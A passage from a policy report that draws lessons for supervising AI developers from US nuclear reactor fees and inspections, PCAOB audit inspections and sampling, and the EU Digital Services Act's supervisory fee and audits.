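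The annual fee covers work that belongs to no single plant, including research, rule-making, computer systems and, this year, part of the cost of relocating offices. For operating reactors the calculation is

annual fee = (cost of regulating reactors − hourly charges + adjustments) / number of reactors.

In 2026 that is ($682.4 million − $158.6 million + $3.8 million) / 95, or $5.554 million per reactor. Operators also pay $325,000 per reactor towards regulating spent fuel and closed plants, for a total of $5.879 million. The fee is the same for every large reactor, whatever its output. The NRC has a sliding scale for small modular reactors, but none is operating yet. The EU's supervisory fee on large online platforms, by contrast, depends partly on the size of the service.

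### What happens to the fee when reactors close

Thirteen US reactors have closed since 2000, and four have started or restarted. Most recently, the Palisades plant in Michigan, which had shut down, returned to the list of operating reactors that pay fees.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount to recover through annual fees | $500.0 million | $527.6 million |
| Operating reactors | 94 | 95 |
| Annual fee per reactor | $5.319 million | $5.554 million |

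Without Palisades, the other 94 reactors would each have paid about $5.613 million in 2026, so its return saved each of them about $59,000. Growth in the amount the agency had to recover added about $294,000 to each bill, roughly five times what the additional payer saved.

The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act limits the annual fee for an operating reactor, as far as practicable, to the 2015 fee plus inflation. For 2026 the limit is $6.537 million, and the actual fee is 15% below it, so reactors pay less in real terms than they did in 2015. Reactor closures may still have pushed the fee up, but lower costs or new exclusions have more than offset any increase.

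If 15 more reactors closed, leaving 80, and the amount to recover stayed at $527.6 million, the fee would pass the limit. The NRC is supposed by law to recover its costs and keep the fee under the limit, and it could no longer do both. It would have to cut its work or ask Congress for the difference.

Congress has also excluded certain costs from the fees. New exclusions under the 2024 ADVANCE Act came to $40 million in 2026. The act gives applicants for advanced reactors a reduced rate of $154 an hour, and the excluded costs include the overheads that this rate doesn't cover.

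The nuclear fee only mildly tests how having few payers affects each one's bill, because losing one of 95 reactors raises the others' share of a fixed cost by just 1.1%. With five AI developers, losing one would raise the others' share by 25%, which is more than the 18% increase that would take the reactor fee to its legal limit. If fees for AI developers were capped, the supervisor would need a second source of money. Otherwise, one company's departure could force it to cut staff even though its work on the other four stayed the same.

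### The cut in inspection hours

In July 2025 the NRC told inspectors to aim for the minimum number of samples in each procedure, where they had normally aimed for a number between the minimum and the maximum. In February 2026 King proposed a much larger change, partly to carry out the ADVANCE Act and an executive order from President Trump. The table shows the yearly hours of direct inspection at a typical site, including the 2025 change and a companion proposal on security.

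| Subject | Earlier hours | Proposed hours | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | 30% |
| Emergency planning | 144 | 63 | 56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | 38% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | 48% |
| Indicators, problem-solving and events | 327 | 165 | 50% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | 38% |

According to *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the commissioners approved the plan with changes on March 25. They kept the team inspection of how plants fix their own problems, which King had wanted to drop, but made it smaller and moved it to every three years. They also changed a 175-hour engineering inspection from every year to every three years. The first change adds about 35 hours a year to the proposal and the second removes about 117, which would leave roughly 1,160 hours, a cut of 42%. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*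 gives the reduction as 38%. In April the commissioners also voted to phase out NRC-led security drills by 2028. Plant owners will lead the drills and the NRC will observe, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

King argues that plants have become much safer while inspection has hardly changed. Events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60% over 25 years. Since 2020 reactors have had about half as many emergency shutdowns a year as in 2000–04. Baseline inspection hours had fallen by only 7%. Jeremy Groom, then acting head of the NRC's reactor office, told staff that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency planning produce few findings because operators now manage these areas well.

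These trends don't show how many hours a plant needs. Inspection may be one reason that plants improved, but King concedes that the data can't establish an exact relationship between hours and safety. The NRC gave every plant much the same baseline, so hours differed little between plants, whereas economists have used such differences to measure the effect of bank supervision. King also lists drawbacks, including that inspectors may miss hidden design faults and notice declining performance later.

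Critics worry as much about the agency's independence as about inspection hours. Nilsen (2026) reported in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* that Allison MacFarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed to the 2011 Fukushima disaster, before which Japanese regulators had in effect let the plant's owner police itself. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed. The employee didn't expect the cuts to cause a major accident, but did expect inspectors to overlook more. In September, senators sent the NRC a letter asking it to justify its many rule changes and show how their cost affects fees (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

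The savings are small compared with the fees. Chairman Ho Nieh told a Senate hearing that changes to oversight had saved around $9 million and 40 full-time posts, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*. The $9 million is 1.3% of what the NRC budgeted for operating reactors in 2026, or about $95,000 per reactor. Direct inspection was never a large part of the fees. Even the earlier 2,018 hours were only about 1.4 years of one employee's direct working time, not counting preparation, reports and the residents' routine observation. Staff losses may matter more than the new schedule. Commissioner Bradley Crowell said the agency had lost 510 people in 16 months, many of them senior, and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

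It will be hard to tell whether the cuts did any harm. The NRC plans to finish a review by December 2028, and the commissioners have said they could restore inspections if safety declines significantly. But they approved a rule under which inspectors formally document a low-level finding only if the fault had an actual effect, such as making safety equipment unavailable. That rule alone will probably reduce the number of recorded findings. At least one NRC official formally disagreed with it.

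### What an AI supervisor could borrow

Minimum sample numbers would suit the parts of an AI developer's work that recur. A supervisor could require its staff to examine, say, 30 incident files and 12 changes to access rights at each developer every year, and allow them to examine more if those raised concerns. This would stop a busy official from quietly skipping a developer, and all five would know they were getting at least the same basic scrutiny. The NRC has also decided to inspect emergency-planning work only once per period when an owner runs it centrally for several plants. A supervisor could likewise inspect a developer's protection of its model weights once per period if one security team covers every model.

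Choosing the samples would be harder for AI models. Nuclear inspectors can compare the importance of a pump and a valve because both appear in a calculation of the chance of core damage. Without a similar calculation for AI, officials would have to judge for themselves which files matter most, and they might judge badly in the first years.

American nuclear plants are about 42 years old on average, and their basic designs seldom change. The NRC had 25 years of results from much the same reactors before it reduced inspections, and it can wait until the end of 2028 to find out whether it cut too much. An AI developer will have replaced the models its supervisor first examined long before a comparable record could build up. A good record with earlier models is weaker evidence about the next one, so an AI supervisor would have less reason to cut its hours after a few years without problems.

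## Inspecting the auditors of public companies: how files are sampled

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. Congress created it in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, oversees it. Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) together audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market by value (Jha 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*).

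A supervisor of AI developers would be in a similar position, overseeing a handful of firms, each with more records than the supervisor's staff could read. Nuclear inspectors choose their samples by risk. The PCAOB mostly does the same, but it also picks some files at random, and the two methods support different conclusions.

### How an inspection works

The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years if it audits 100 or fewer. Inspectors choose which audits to review, and the firm can't limit or influence the choice, according to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*. The law gives the Board the power to choose, as reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7214*.

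Inspectors usually pick recently completed audits and read only parts of each. They concentrate on complicated areas, such as how a client records its revenue, and areas where they have often found faults. They read the working papers (the auditor's record of its tests and conclusions) and interview the people who did the work. If something looks wrong, they discuss it with the firm and then set it out in writing. The firm can reply before the PCAOB decides whether to report it.

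Part I.A of the published report contains the most serious findings, in which the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The client's accounts may still be right, but inspectors often can't tell, because they see the auditor's papers and the client's public statements but not the client's own books. Similarly, an official who reads only an AI developer's test records might learn that staff tested a model carelessly, but not whether the model is dangerous.

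Criticisms of a firm's quality control, meaning its general arrangements for doing audits properly, stay private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix the problems, but investors may never learn about them.

### The results for 2025

In 2025, inspectors reviewed 64 files at each of the four largest firms. They chose 48 by risk and 12 at random. A special team chose the other four to look at current topics, such as audit work that firms send to offshore centres. The table shows how many files had Part I.A deficiencies at these firms and at the next two largest, BDO and Grant Thornton. The figures come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) and from PCAOB reports.

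| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 (21%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 22 of 59 (37%) | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 (26%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| PwC | 10 of 57 (18%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| BDO | 25 of 29 (86%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Grant Thornton | 15 of 28 (54%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |

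The combined rate for the four largest firms fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Across all 143 firms and 780 audits that the PCAOB inspected in 2025, the rate fell from 38% to 23%.

The PCAOB changed a great deal over the same period. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025. In January 2026 the SEC named a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other members, leaving only one member of the previous Board (SEC, 2026). Logothetis had spent forty years at EY before retiring in 2019. The PCAOB's budget also fell, according to *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms* (Ellis, 2026).

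George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that audits improved as much as the figures suggest. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), Kramer calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. The four reports were also dated up to two months apart, with EY's the latest, whereas the previous year's all shared a date. Firms can ask the Board to change a draft report and the SEC to review a final one, and Kramer suspects that one or more firms got findings removed. That whole process is confidential, and Kramer admits that the explanation is speculative.

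There is some evidence against it. In September 2025, four months before the SEC named the new Board, acting chairman George Botic announced better preliminary results for the largest firms, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). Rates also fell at most kinds of smaller firm. EY attributes its own result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. None of this explains why the fall was so steep, and Logothetis said in October that the PCAOB was still trying to identify the causes.

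By Kramer's calculation, random variation would produce a fall this large only about once in 14,000 times. But the calculation assumes that the files from both years were drawn at random from similar pools, and about four-fifths of them were not. It also cannot rule out that inspectors picked easier audits in 2025 or judged the same faults more leniently.

### Why risk-selected files do not describe the rest

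The PCAOB cautions that its selection is not a representative sample of a firm's audits. Suppose a firm has 1,000 files, with a fault rate of 20% in 200 difficult files and 2% in the other 800. The firm has 40 + 16 = 56 faulty files, or 5.6%. If inspectors take 48 files from the difficult group and 12 at random from the whole, they can expect to find about 10 faulty files out of 60, or 17%, which is about three times the true rate even though they have made no mistakes.

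The bias could also go the other way if inspectors misjudge where the problems are. And the reported rate can change from year to year merely because inspectors choose different kinds of audit. Banking agencies' reviews of shared loans also concentrate on risky cases, so their results are hard to generalise from.

The reports on the four firms allow a rough check on how well the PCAOB's inspectors choose files. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) and *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) each give the number of deficient files that inspectors had chosen by risk. The totals below combine these numbers with the figures for PwC.

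| Year | Deficient among files chosen by risk | Deficient among all other files |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 47 of 171 (27%) | 12 of 59 (20%) |
| 2024 | 45 of 192 (23%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |
| 2025 | 19 of 192 (10%) | 1 of 64 (2%) |

Over the three years, inspectors found deficiencies in 20% of the files chosen by risk and 10% of the others, so choosing by risk roughly doubled their chance of finding a deficiency. This is not a clean comparison of risk-based and random selection, because the other files include the special team's. At PwC, for example, one deficient file in 2025 was not chosen by risk, but the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) doesn't specify whether it was chosen at random.

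Inspectors found no deficiencies in the 12 randomly selected files at Deloitte, EY and KPMG in 2025. This offers only limited reassurance, because even if 22% of a firm's files were deficient, a random sample of 12 would contain no deficient files about one time in twenty.

The PCAOB has known about this problem since at least 2015, when its chairman, James Doty, asked whether some random selection would help show how common deficiencies are (Whitehouse 2015). Another board member, Jeanette Franzel, said the aim was a more accurate picture of audit quality, especially at the four largest firms, according to CFO. Ten years later, randomly selected files make up just under a fifth of those inspected at each firm.

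An AI supervisor could keep the two kinds of file apart and publish a rate for each. It could also sort a developer's records into groups, sample randomly within each, and weight each group's result by its share of all records. In the example above, this gives the correct rate of 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%. Inspectors could still spend most of their time on the difficult files.

### How many records to examine

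Suppose an AI developer keeps a record of every safety test, stating what staff ran, what they found and who read the result. It has N records, of which d are faulty, and an official examines n of them at random. The official misses the problem only if all n come from the N − d sound records. There are C(N, n) ways of choosing n records from N, and C(N − d, n) of these contain no faulty record. The detection probability, the chance of finding at least one, is therefore

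P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n).

When n is small compared with N, every draw has about the same chance, d/N, of turning up a faulty record. The formula then simplifies to

P ≈ 1 − (1 − d/N)^n.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty record, the official needs a sample large enough to bring (1 − d/N)^n to 0.05 or less. If 5% of records are faulty, this takes 59 records, because 0.95^59 is 0.048. If 1% are faulty, it takes 299. Dividing 3 by the share of faulty records gives a quick approximation of the sample size.

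| Records held | Sample needed if 5% are faulty | Sample needed if 1% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 55 | 211 |
| 10,000 | 59 | 294 |
| Very many | 59 | 299 |

Once a developer holds thousands of records, holding more hardly increases the size of the random sample a supervisor needs. Sampling a very large developer's records therefore takes little more of the supervisor's time than sampling a smaller one's.

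With five developers, the supervisor has to draw a full sample from each, which comes to 295 records (5 × 59) to detect a 5% fault rate, or 1,495 to detect 1%. If each record took two hours to read, 295 records would take 590 hours, less than a third of the time the NRC used to spend each year on inspections at one typical nuclear site. Dividing a single sample of 59 among the five would leave about 12 records each and reduce the chance of detecting a 5% fault rate at a given developer to 46%. Even with full samples, if all five developers had a 5% fault rate, the chance of detecting it at all five would be only 77% (0.95^5).

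Measuring a fault rate takes more records than detecting a fault. An official who finds 3 faulty records among 59 would estimate a fault rate of 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. That may be enough to open an investigation but not to rank the five developers.

The formulas also assume that officials recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only half, they need 119 records instead of 59 to detect a 5% fault rate. The share they recognise depends partly on how much other information they can see, and researchers have begun to study this effect in experiments with AI auditors.

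How the official draws the sample also affects the chance of finding a problem. Suppose a developer has 20 models with 100 test records each, and a broken testing tool has spoiled every record for one model. A random sample of 59 from all 2,000 records has a 95% chance of including a spoiled one. Picking one model at random and reading all 100 of its records has only a 5% chance and takes nearly twice the work.

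Sampling works only if the list of records is complete. An audit firm can't easily hide a client from the PCAOB, since listed companies publish their auditor's report. But an AI developer decides which tests to record, and a test that staff ran and then deleted can't be sampled. An AI supervisor could compare the list with records that are harder to alter, such as logs from the computers that ran the tests.

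### One critical fault

Random sampling works well for finding repeated faults but poorly for finding an isolated one. If only one record is faulty, the chance of finding it equals the fraction of records read. An official who reads 299 of 2,000 records has a 15% chance of finding it, and would have to read 1,900 for a 95% chance.

With AI models, a single event may matter most. A developer could document 1,999 of 2,000 tests perfectly and leave out of its report the one in which a model gave useful help with a pathogen. Officials who read 100 of the 2,000 records at random would have a 5% chance of finding it. If they could use their knowledge to narrow the search to 100 records, and were right about where the problem lies four times out of five, their chance would be 80%.

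So a supervisor should examine all the most important records, such as decisions to release a model and the final tests of its safeguards, since there are few of them. Random selection is useful for the rest. It can reveal that officials misjudged which records were important, and it means the developer cannot safely neglect any category of record.

### When a penalty deters

Officials need not find every violation to discourage violations. In the standard economic account, which goes back to work by Gary Becker in the 1960s, a company that cares only about money will comply if

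detection probability × penalty > gain from the violation.

Suppose a developer would save $2 million by skipping some of its tests. If it skips 5% of them and the supervisor reads 59 records, the chance of detection is 95%, and any penalty above $2.1 million is enough to outweigh the savings. If it skips a single test and the chance of detection is 15%, the penalty has to exceed $13.3 million. New York's law caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, which at a 15% chance of detection would outweigh only a gain of up to $150,000. Releasing a leading model a few weeks early is probably worth far more than that.

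Companies also care about their reputation and about how long an investigation might delay their next product, so a supervisor that can hold up a release may deter violations that a fine would not. But the condition holds only if detection leads to a penalty, and often it doesn't. A deficiency in a PCAOB report is not a finding that the firm has done something punishable. Enforcement is a separate process, and it slowed sharply in 2025. The PCAOB concluded 28 audit cases that year before Williams left in July and five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). More than 98% of the year's $17.6 million in penalties came from the earlier cases.

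In November 2026 the PCAOB divided its enforcement staff into five specialised units, including one for the global network firms (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*). It is too early to know whether the number of cases will recover.

### How KPMG obtained the list

All the calculations above assume that the firm doesn't know which files the inspectors will open. But in 2015, when KPMG was doing badly in inspections, it hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the inspectors had selected. Over the next two years, KPMG got more of this information from people still at the PCAOB, one of whom later joined the firm and another of whom wanted a job there.

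Senior people at KPMG used the list for 2016 to go back over audits that inspectors were about to examine. The firm had already issued its opinions on those companies, but staff revised some of the working papers. In early 2017 a partner who had heard about the leaks reported them internally. KPMG told the authorities and dismissed the people involved. In 2019 it paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its staff in training exams.

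A firm that gets the list of files to be inspected can repair those few dozen and leave the rest as they are. The inspection then finds little wrong, and its results mislead everyone who relies on them. Random selection doesn't prevent this, because a firm can prepare for a leaked random sample as easily as for any other.

The leak also depended on jobs, because people who knew the PCAOB's plans were valuable to KPMG and some of them hoped to work there. A supervisor of five AI developers would have a small staff, many of whom might know the whole inspection plan. It could make officials wait before they join a developer, and let fewer people see the plan. It could also draw the sample only after the developer has handed over a fixed copy of its records. A leak would then not help the developer, because any later change to a record would show up against the copy.

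### Using the firms' own risk ratings

Logothetis wants the PCAOB to rely more on each audit firm's own assessment of which clients and accounts are risky when it chooses what to inspect. This could allow inspectors to look at more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Firms know their clients better than inspectors do, but a firm that influences the risk ratings also influences which audits are selected. A partner who wants to avoid inspection therefore has a reason to rate a client as low-risk. Regular random checks on clients rated low-risk would weaken that incentive.

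Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that the PCAOB also plans to spend less effort on individual files and more on firms' systems of quality control. On November 2, 2026, the SEC approved changes to the rule that requires firms to design such systems and report on them every year. Earlier that year, the PCAOB asked the public what its inspection reports should contain under this approach, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026).

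Inspecting systems can reveal a single cause of many faults, such as a training programme that teaches auditors to skip a step, and it takes fewer hours than reading hundreds of files. However, a company's staff may ignore an excellent written procedure, and inspectors can only find this out by opening some files. An AI supervisor that read only safety frameworks would be relying on the developers to follow them.

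### Whether inspections improve audits

The fall in deficiency rates can't settle whether inspections work, since the inspectors themselves produce the figures. Researchers have looked for effects elsewhere.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, studied how investors reacted to companies' earnings news. Inspections began at different times for different companies, depending on their auditor and when their financial year ended, so the economists could compare companies already covered with those not yet covered. Share prices responded more strongly to earnings news once a company's auditor was subject to inspection, which suggests that investors found the numbers more believable. The staggered start makes it less likely that some other reform explains the result. But investors' trust is an indirect measure of what inspections achieved, because inspections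 that changed little might still have reassured them.

*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) found that when inspectors reported more deficiencies in a firm's audits of internal controls (the checks that keep a company's accounts accurate), the firm went on to give more clients a failing opinion on their controls. The increase included clients whose accounts turned out to contain errors, and whose controls therefore deserved to fail, which suggests that auditors were not simply failing more companies to protect themselves. Audit fees also rose, so clients paid for at least part of the extra work.

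Inspection may also drive weak firms out of the market. In *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing listed companies between 2001 and 2008. On average, they were of lower quality than those that stayed, and their former clients became more likely to receive a warning that the company might not survive. The reforms of 2002 also imposed many other costs on small firms, so the exits can't be attributed to inspections alone.

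These studies draw on hundreds of audit firms or thousands of clients, so nobody could repeat them with five AI developers. A supervisor that wanted to know whether its inspections worked would have to plan for that from the start. For example, it could choose at random which kinds of record to examine closely each year, then check whether those improved faster than the others.

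## Very large online platforms in the EU: a supervisory fee and annual audits

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on online platforms. It puts the largest platforms and search engines under the supervision of the European Commission, the EU's executive. They must pay the Commission a yearly fee for this supervision and hire private auditors to check whether they have complied with the Act.

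This regime covers services that at least 45 million people, about 10% of the EU's population, use each month. The company must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, as Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. On August 31, 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a very large search engine, making it the first AI chatbot included, according to Hajdari (2026) in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The list now has 28 services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

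### From cost estimate to bill

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out how to calculate the fee. By the end of each June, the Commission publishes an estimate of what supervision will cost in the following year, counting staff, computer systems, studies and outside experts. It then divides the cost among the services:

service's share = C × (U × T) / (sum of U × T for all services).

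C is the estimated cost. T is the fraction of the current year in which the service was under the rules. U is 1 for a service with 45 to 55 million monthly users in the EU and rises by 0.2 for every further 10 million, so a service with 100 million users pays twice as much as one with 50 million.

Next, the Commission adds up the shares for each company's services and caps the total at 0.05% of the worldwide profit of the company's whole corporate group in the preceding financial year. A company that made a loss pays nothing. The Commission divides any amount above the caps among the companies still below theirs, and repeats this until it has assigned the full cost.

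PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT, which gives a U of 3.2. If the coefficients of all services added up to 80 (an invented figure) and the cost was €58.5 million, ChatGPT's share for a full year would be about €2.3 million. OpenAI would owe the full amount only if its profit was at least €4.7 billion. Its charge for 2026 will be close to zero whatever its profit, because a service's duties begin four months after designation, and for ChatGPT that falls at the very end of the year.

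### The totals so far

The figures in the table come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024), its 2025 and 2026 editions, and the Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation of the amount* (2026), which gives the latest estimate. Staff numbers are full-time equivalents.

| Fee charged in | Total fees | To cover | Actual cost | Staff |
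|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €45.2 million | 2024 | €45.8 million | 81 |
| 2024 | €58.2 million | 2025 | €42.6 million | 138 |
| 2025 | €54.8 million | 2026 | Not yet reported | Not yet reported |
| 2026 | €42.9 million (planned) | 2027 | €58.5 million (forecast) | 270 (planned) |

The planned fee for 2026 is low because the Commission is deducting a surplus from 2025, when it hired more slowly than it expected and spent €15.7 million less than it had collected. The companies paying in 2026 share the deduction in proportion to what they owe, so a company that has left the list since 2024 gets nothing back.

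Platforms pay by December for the following year, so the Commission has the money before it needs it. But the fee didn't pay for setting up the system. From November 2022 to the end of 2023, the Commission spent €26.1 million from the general EU budget on work that the fee now covers. More than half of that went to agreements with its own research centre for technical expertise. An AI office funded by fees would also need public money to start, unless the law let it charge developers before it had any staff.

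In 2025 the Commission had fewer than six staff for each of the 24 services then on the list. The New York Fed had about 21 people for each of its largest banks, though the comparison is loose because Google alone runs five of the services. About half of the Commission's spending that year went on costs other than its own staff, including €5 million to the EU's intellectual property office and €3.5 million for outside experts. With these resources it sent more than 80 requests for information, opened four formal investigations and issued seven preliminary findings against platforms. It also fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act.

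### How a profit cap moves the cost

*Meta european union digital services act monitoring compliance charge challenge*, on thevergetoday.pages.dev, cites a Bloomberg report that Alphabet, Google's parent, would pay €22.1 million of the first fee, Meta €11 million and TikTok €3.9 million. Together, these amounts make up 82% of the total. Amazon and X were likely to pay nothing because of the cap, and Snapchat's owner confirmed to BNN Bloomberg (2023) that it would pay nothing either.

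Meta probably paid the maximum fee, since €11 million is 0.05% of €22 billion, roughly the group's profit in 2022. If so, Alphabet bore even more of the costs that loss-making companies avoided.

Meta and TikTok both objected. Meta told SiliconANGLE (2024) that a company with many users can pay nothing, even if it needs more regulatory attention than the companies that pay. The Commission argues in the fee regulation that a fee should reflect what a company can afford. The cap does protect a service that has grown quickly without making money, but X probably paid nothing in 2023 and also received the first fine, so it is unlikely to have been cheap to supervise.

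A company's fee can also change abruptly when its profits do. Amazon was expected to pay nothing in 2023, but by March 2026 it was in court over its 2025 fee, which suggests that the fee was large enough to contest.

The effect would be stronger with only a few AI developers. Suppose supervising five developers costs €50 million a year and all five have the same number of users. Developer A belongs to a very profitable group, B is fairly profitable and the other three lose money.

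| Developer | Profit | Share by users | Cap (0.05% of profit) | Final fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €100 billion | €10 million | €50 million | €40 million |
| B | €20 billion | €10 million | €10 million | €10 million |
| C | Loss | €10 million | €0 | €0 |
| D | Loss | €10 million | €0 | €0 |
| E | Loss | €10 million | €0 | €0 |

Developer A pays its own share of the fee and the shares of three competitors. If its profit fell to €60 billion, its cap would be €30 million, and no other company could pay the remaining €10 million. The EU regulation requires the Commission to keep redistributing the unpaid amount until none remains, which is possible only while at least one company is below its cap. Raising €50 million requires the companies to have combined profits of at least €100 billion.

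This problem could realistically arise with AI developers, because a developer can have very large sales and still report a loss after paying for computing. Accounting charges, which made up most of Anthropic's net loss in the third quarter of 2026, would lower the cap just as much as spending on computing. Google's AI work, by contrast, belongs to a highly profitable group, so under the EU's formula Alphabet could pay for the supervision of its rivals.

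A fee that did not depend on profit would also cover large companies that lose money. American reactor fees work this way, and New York will charge large AI developers pro rata. A cap based on revenue would still protect small companies. At 0.05% of revenue, a developer with sales of €20 billion could owe up to €10 million even in a year of heavy losses.

### The fight over counting users

Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, and won on procedural grounds on September 10, 2025. The dispute was about the number of users. Companies count users in different ways, and some had kept their figures or methods confidential, so the Commission made its own estimates with data from the outside firms Sensor Tower and Similarweb. It attached a description of its method to each company's fee decision.

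The General Court accepted much of this in *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025). It held that the Commission could apply one method to all the companies and had good reason to doubt that their own counts were comparable. But it considered the user count an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have put the method in a delegated act, a type of regulation on which it must consult national experts and to which the European Parliament and member states' governments can object. The Commission had bypassed that check by attaching the method to individual decisions.

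The court annulled TikTok's fee decision but kept it in effect until the Commission corrects the mistake, for up to 12 months after the judgment becomes final. The judges reasoned that an immediate refund could have left the Commission without money to supervise anyone. The court did the same for Meta, as de la Vega (2025) reports in *General Court annuls implementing decisions determining the supervisory fee*. Because the procedural point settled the case, the court did not rule on TikTok's separate complaints about the profit cap and about charging one company for another's unpaid share.

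A Commission spokesperson told PYMNTS that the ruling required "a purely formal correction" and that the Commission had 12 months to make it. But the Commission appealed against both judgments in November 2025 (Brandstätter, 2025, *Meta, TikTok facing EU Commission appeal against supervisory fee court ruling*). The judgments are not final while the appeals continue, so the 12 months have not started. The Commission's June 2026 cost estimate still relied on the 2023 regulation, and the method for counting users was still unsettled in August (Brandstätter, 2026, *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*).

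By March 2026, companies had brought eleven cases over fees charged in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Google had joined Meta and TikTok, followed by Amazon, the fashion retailer Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat. The companies have nevertheless kept paying. Meta made its 2024 payment eight days late, with interest, and every company paid on time in 2025.

TikTok spent several years litigating a fee of about €4 million, and if a fee were split among five AI developers, each developer's share could easily be larger. A legislature would be safest defining the measure of size in the law, in enough detail that officials have little left to decide. Revenue would be easier to defend than user numbers, because companies already publish audited accounts, while there is no agreed way to count people who reach a model through another company's product.

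### Annual audits

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires each company to pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year. This cost is in addition to the fee, and the 0.05% cap doesn't apply to it. A loss-making platform that owes no fee and the charity that runs Wikipedia must both still pay for an audit.

Auditors can see the company's data, visit its premises and question its staff. They give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and add recommendations unless the opinion is "positive". The company has a month to explain how it will follow them, or why it won't. It must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report, but can remove confidential information.

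A separate Commission regulation, adopted in October 2023, sets out how to conduct the audits. Auditors must reach their conclusions with reasonable assurance, a term from financial auditing for a high but not absolute level of confidence. They may use samples, but the samples must represent the data under review, whereas the PCAOB's inspectors pick most files by risk. Representative samples suit checks on routine decisions, such as checking whether a platform that handles millions of posts gives users the explanations the Act requires.

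Sampling is little help with the most important document, the company's yearly assessment of its own risks. There is only one for each service, and the auditor has to judge whether the company was "diligent" in writing it. The Act doesn't define how much diligence is enough, and the first auditors had no settled professional standard for deciding. The regulation requires companies to give auditors the benchmarks they use to monitor their own compliance. Auditors can start from these benchmarks, but this lets the company influence the standard it is judged by.

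The first audit reports appeared in November 2024. Their overall opinions are a poor guide to how well a platform complied, because a negative conclusion on any one obligation makes the overall opinion negative. A platform with one faulty procedure can get the same result as one that has neglected the safety of children, so readers have to read the conclusion on each obligation. An AI supervisor could avoid this by asking auditors to rate how serious each failure is, as nuclear inspectors do.

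Critics of the audits object most to platforms choosing and paying their own auditors. An auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient with its client, and the market has few auditors and few clients. Ernst & Young, for example, audited both Google's and Meta's services in the first round.

The Act partly protects against this. An auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must agree not to sell it any for 12 months afterwards. Its fee can't depend on the result, and it can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. These rules still leave room for a close relationship. An accounting firm can audit a company while selling it unrelated services, such as tax advice, and ten years is twice as long as the Federal Reserve normally lets its supervisors stay with one bank.

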